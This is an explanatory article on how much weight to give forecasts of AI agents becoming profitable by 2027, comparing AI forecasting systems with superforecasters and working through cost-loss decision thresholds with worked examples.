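Company leaders have seen models that the public hasn't, but they have often predicted commercial success too early and may have shares or subscriptions to sell. A specific fact from them, such as how long an unreleased model has run a shop without help, is better evidence than the probability they give.

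The Manifold market on earning $1 million had only 11 traders, so it deserves less trust than a busy market, where many people lose money if they are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* rates sources of forecasts on a rough scale, where 0 is an average person and 100 is a perfect score. Professional superforecasters get 35, the combined guess of a crowd gets 25, and markets get 25 to 50. The scores mostly concern geopolitics, and some of them are guesses.

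Suppose the reader's estimate for the 2027 question is 10% and someone else says 35%. It might be reasonable to give half the weight to a team of superforecasters or a busy market, which would raise the reader's estimate to 20%; a quarter to a typical AI researcher, which would raise it to 14%; and a tenth to a company leader speaking in public, which would raise it to 11.5%. These weights are judgments, and a good explanation from any of these sources would justify a higher weight.

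### AI forecasting systems

A reader can now also ask an AI system for a forecast. These systems use language models to search for news, look up base rates and write out their reasoning, and the best ones often combine several models. According to an article from *The Economist* reprinted in Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes.

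ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, and on questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster had expected AI to pass this benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

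The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment stands to gain from it because it sells superforecasters' work.

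It also reports that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices the model had been shown. A system that copies the market is as accurate as the market, but its forecasts add no information for a reader who already knows the price.

Contests with live human opponents don't rely on an old baseline. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours. However, the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

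Metaculus tests that more directly by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the table, a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
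| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap of 0.26 points per question was not statistically significant. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The result implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better, but a gap as large as the one in early 2025 is very unlikely.

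Four of the ten human professionals each beat every bot. Choosing good sources mattered much more than having many. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

### From short questions to AI timelines

Most of these questions closed within months. Metaculus based its spring comparison on 297 questions about events between January and May 2026. Developers can also improve a system by giving it old data, asking it about events that have since happened, and repeating this as often as they like. They have thousands of past elections and interest-rate decisions to use, but no past cases of agents becoming reliably profitable.

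AI progress has been especially hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI announced a solution in September. The usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly may work badly in a field that changes this fast. Some experts think the misses are one large error, because all AI abilities rise together, and don't expect it to continue. Either way, an AI system that is excellent at forecasting elections may share human forecasters' bias about AI progress.

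Users can't easily remove that bias with an instruction. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a system asked to assume fast AI progress just raises all its AI-related probabilities, without working out what else would follow.

AI systems are also weak on conditional questions, such as how likely agents are to make a profit if they find customers. In the institute's tests about a year ago, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind top superforecasters.

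Estimating what causes what is even harder. Agents in businesses with a human supervisor might make more money because the supervisor helps, or because owners only pay for supervision when a business is promising. The institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with the real events of 2027.

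An AI forecast of 35% on the 2027 question therefore deserves less weight than the same system's forecast of next month's interest rate, perhaps a quarter instead of a half. The system's reasons may be more useful than its forecast. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues in his newsletter Telling the Future that decision-makers can do little with a single probability unless they know what would raise or lower it. A reader can ask an AI system for each factor separately, check that the factors multiply to its overall figure, and look up any trial it mentions.

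### When the exact figure matters

A more accurate probability is only worth having if it could change what someone does. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. Acting costs C for certain, while not acting costs p × L on average, so acting is worthwhile when

p > C/L

The owner of an online shop that sells templates might fear that agents will undercut her. For $2,000, her landlord will add a clause to her lease that would save her $40,000 in rent if she had to close. The clause is worth buying if the probability that she has to close is above 5% (2,000/40,000). It saves an average of $6,000 in rent if the probability is 15% and $14,000 if it is 35%. She should buy it in both cases, so she doesn't need to know which figure is right.

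She could also spend $50,000 to move into custom design, which would prevent a loss of $200,000. The threshold is now 25%. Her expected loss is $30,000 at 15% and $70,000 at 35%, so she should make the change only at the higher estimate.

If she thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, her probability is 25% and either choice costs her $50,000 on average. If she could find out for certain which figure is right, her average cost would fall to $40,000, because half the time she would skip the precaution and face an expected loss of $30,000. Finding out is therefore worth $10,000 to her. A forecast from superforecasters could cost more than that, while an AI forecast for a few dollars would be worthwhile even if it were much less reliable.

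A small difference between estimates matters little, even when it changes the decision. The web-design firm that could spend $200,000 to avoid losing $1 million should prepare if the probability of the loss is above 20%. Combining 10% and 35% gives 19.7% with log-odds and 22.5% with a plain average, so the firm would prepare only if it used the plain average. But at 19.7%, preparing costs only about $3,000 more than the expected loss, and at 22.5% it saves $25,000 on average.

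Using a forecast of the right event matters more. The firm would lose customers to capable agents even if nobody published a trial, but the middle forecaster's 10% for the 2027 question includes a 45% chance that someone runs and publishes one. Without that factor, the forecaster's other inputs give 76% × 30%, or 23%, which is above the firm's threshold. The 23% is only a rough guide because those inputs describe newly founded businesses, but using the 10% would clearly be a mistake.

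### What to do with a bare 35%

Sometimes a figure comes with no criteria, date or reasoning, as in "there's a 35% chance that AI agents will be making money by 2027". A reader can handle it as follows:

1. Write down your own estimate before looking into the figure, so that it doesn't influence you more than it should.
2. Ask what event and deadline the forecaster had in mind. If you can't find out, list the likely meanings and your own probability for each. Someone who gives one documented year of profit 52% and the 2027 question 10% should lower the estimate slightly under the first meaning and raise it under the second.
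3. Find out when the forecaster chose the number. A 35% from before the latest models and trials may be out of date.
4. Trace the figure to its origin, and count people who repeat it as one source.
5. Ask what the forecaster knows, how similar forecasts turned out, and what he or she gains from being believed. If you can't answer any of these, give the figure no more than a tenth of the weight, which moves 10% to at most 11.5%.
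6. Compare your old and new estimates with C/L. If both are on the same side, stop there.
7. If you pass the result on, give your original estimate as well as the combined one, and name the person whose forecast you used.
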